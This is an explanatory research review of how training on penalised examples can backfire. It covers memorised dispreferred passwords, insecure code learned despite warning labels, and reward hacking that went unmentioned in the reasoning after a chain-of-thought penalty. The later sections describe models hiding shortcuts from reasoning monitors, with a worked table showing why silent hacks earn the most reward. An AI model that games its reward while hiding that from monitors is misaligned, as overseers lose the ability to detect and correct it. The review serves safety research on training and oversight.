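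Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, called this "negative knowledge" and tested whether a model could also use it to write the penalised text. The motivating case is a model that finds and exploits a bug in its developer's code. The developer gives that attempt the lowest reward, but the penalty may make the model remember the bug, and the model may later write it somewhere else.

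The experiment used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and 2,560 passwords of 16 tokens each.

1. Fine-tune the model on random passwords that follow the word "regular", until it does as well as it can without memorising any.
2. Train with DPO on pairs that also follow "regular". A random password is the preferred response and one of the 2,560 is the dispreferred one. Half of the network stays frozen.
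3. Fine-tune the model to write 95% of the dispreferred passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the DPO training after "regular".

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as text to avoid. Yet after "reverse", the model at one point in step 3 gave their tokens 13% more probability than chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. The result held across eight runs and was statistically significant. Roger measured each run at its best moment, which biases the figure upwards, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

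The 13% applies to single tokens. Over 16 tokens, it makes the model about seven times as likely as a random guess to produce the whole password. A random guess is right only once in about $4 \times 10^{22}$ tries, so the model was still extremely unlikely to write out a complete password.

Roger's explanation is that the model memorises the passwords in a circuit with two parts. One part recalls the next token, and the other lowers or raises that token's score depending on the prefix. Step 3 trains the second part to raise the score after "reverse". If the first part works the same way for all 2,560 passwords, the change also applies to the 128 that the model never practised writing.

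The effect depends on narrow conditions. It disappeared without the two prefixes, and also without freezing half the network, which Roger did so that the model could recover the passwords in other contexts. (The paper mostly says the second half was frozen, but in one place it says the first.) For some Pythia models, the effect appeared only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the total.

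Step 3 also rewarded the model directly for using what it had learned from penalties. An ordinary training run would need a similar incentive. For example, Roger suggests that failed programs might contain correct functions that appear nowhere else in the data, and that later training on writing correct programs would reward the model for recalling them.

Roger expects long runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback to give the same result as DPO. This result seems less likely when the model trains only on its own samples, because the model would have to write a password by chance before training could penalise it for doing so. The bug is a more realistic case, since a model can find a bug by exploring.

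No direct replication seems to have appeared, but later work shows that DPO leaves traces of dispreferred responses. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tried to tell whether a response had been in the preference data. Their test compares the response's probability under the trained model and a reference model, and treats an unusually large fall as a sign that training penalised it. They scored the test by how often it ranks a random training example above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on Stack Exchange answers, the score for dispreferred responses was 0.76 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO, which uses the preference pairs only to train a reward model.

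The score was already 0.61 after SFT alone, so DPO probably accounts for only part of the trace. On film reviews, an easier task, DPO scored only 0.59. The test also requires the tester to already have the response, so it shows that the model retains information about the text but not that the model would write it.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that models were more likely to reproduce preference data in their output after training on it directly with IPO than after reinforcement learning with a reward model. However, they mainly tested examples labelled as good, so this is only indirect evidence about examples labelled as bad.

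A language model may remember the text of its negative examples, and penalising it for a password, a home address or an unpatched vulnerability does not delete that information. Developers can usually replace the secret with a placeholder and keep the rest of what the example teaches. When the secret is the whole point of the example, they can train a reward model on it instead, so that the language model never trains on the text itself.

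### Warnings that become part of the text

Roger's effect depends on the model applying its prefixes consistently, even to passwords it has never practised writing. Training on labelled failures can go wrong for the opposite reason, when the model produces the bad text in ordinary answers despite the label.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure code. Enkhbayar trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, mostly on clean code, with a small share of text about vulnerabilities. In one condition, warnings such as "DO NOT USE" surrounded the insecure code. The test prompts asked for functions that could easily contain a vulnerability, such as database queries and login checks.

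| Added training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar does not state the sample size, but all six rates for insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been 30 outputs per condition. In that case, the model wrote insecure code 23 times after training with warnings and 25 times without them. A sample this small cannot show that the warnings had no effect, and they could have reduced the true rate by as much as 20 points. But the rise from 5 outputs to 23 is far too large to be chance. The rates in the last three rows are too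 close to the untrained model's to be sure of any difference.

The last column helps to explain the result. The probability of writing a warning $w$ followed by insecure code $c$ is

$$\pi_\theta(w, c \mid x) = \pi_\theta(w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(c \mid x, w)$$

SFT on the whole text raises both the probability that the model writes a warning and the probability that it writes insecure code after one. After training, the model put warning text in every output, so the first probability was close to 1, and how often insecure code followed depended only on the second. The warning could not keep the code out of ordinary answers because the model wrote the warning itself.

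Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there. The experiment supports this for warnings inside the training target. It is weaker evidence about labels in the prompt, where the developer chooses the label at test time. The methods that label failures use prompt labels of this kind, and their models still reproduced some of the mistakes.

A second experiment examined a different model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature associated with code execution measured 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar takes this as evidence that the model does not distinguish describing a vulnerability from creating one. But the model was writing insecure code both with and without the warning,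 so much of its activity would probably be the same anyway. Comparing insecure code with prose descriptions of the vulnerability would be a better test.

Enkhbayar also tried to remove the habit after training:

- **Prompts.** Instructions to write secure code, to act as a security expert or to reason about security first made no difference. Telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced insecure code to 0%. But the prompt experiments seem to have started from a rate of 7%, not 76.7%, so there was little to remove.
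- **Switching off features while the model writes.** Setting four related features to zero left the rate of insecure code at 88%.
- **Switching off features during fine-tuning.** With the same features held at zero during training, the rate fell to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability. Enkhbayar reports no run with randomly chosen features, which would show whether these four mattered.

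Preventing the problem looks easier than repairing it. A developer can put the insecure code in the prompt and compute the loss only on the corrected version, much as the plan-repair model described earlier learned from broken plans. Describing the mistake in prose may also be safer than showing it. Using a negative gradient to lower the code's probability brings back the risk that the model memorises it, which matters if the code reveals a real vulnerability.

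### Penalising the sign of a shortcut

Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a shortcut, such as a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models that reason in writing before they answer often mention the shortcut, so a person or another model can catch it by reading the reasoning. Developers might then consider penalising the model when its reasoning reveals a shortcut.

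*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

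A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have grown from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most hacks were still discussed in the reasoning, but it had become a much worse measure of how many there were.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which can happen in reinforcement learning without such a penalty.

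The advantage calculation from the section on reinforcement learning shows how this can happen. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. The table compares a penalty of 0.6 for mentioning the shortcut with the same penalty for taking it. The baseline is the average reward. The shares and rewards are invented.

| Attempt | Share | Reward, mention penalised | Advantage | Reward, shortcut penalised | Advantage |
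|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 40% | 0.4 | −0.085 | 0.4 | −0.055 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 5% | 1.0 | +0.515 | 0.4 | −0.055 |
| Honest | 55% | 0.5 | +0.015 | 0.5 | +0.045 |

When training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, taking the shortcut silently has by far the largest advantage, whereas only honest attempts gain when training penalises the shortcut itself. In practice, penalising the shortcut requires a way to recognise it from the solution alone. A detector that relies on the model's reasoning mostly catches the shortcuts that the model mentions, so it acts like a penalty on mentioning them, even if the developer intended to penalise the shortcuts themselves.

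The same problem remains without negative gradients. If a developer uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning and deletes every attempt that mentions a shortcut, the attempts that take a shortcut without mentioning it stay in the data as examples to imitate. In the table, their share would rise from 5% of all attempts to 8% of those remaining.

OpenAI reported a similar result in 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*, where agents trained too strongly against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intent while still exploiting flaws in their tasks. Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings as inconsistent on whether it makes reasoning harder to monitor. The table suggests that the effect depends partly on whether the shortcut still earns reward when the model doesn't mention it.

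The reward is therefore the first thing to fix. Better tests, or an environment that closes the loophole, make shortcuts less rewarding whether or not the model mentions them in its reasoning. Monitors of written reasoning are more useful for finding loopholes and measuring how often models use them, and they stay informative for longer if their verdicts never enter the reward. Developers also need to check what their graders can see, since Google's penalty reached the reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at another developer ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning). It warns that if developers use the affected model's reasoning as starting data for later models, those models may partly inherit the habit of leaving things out.
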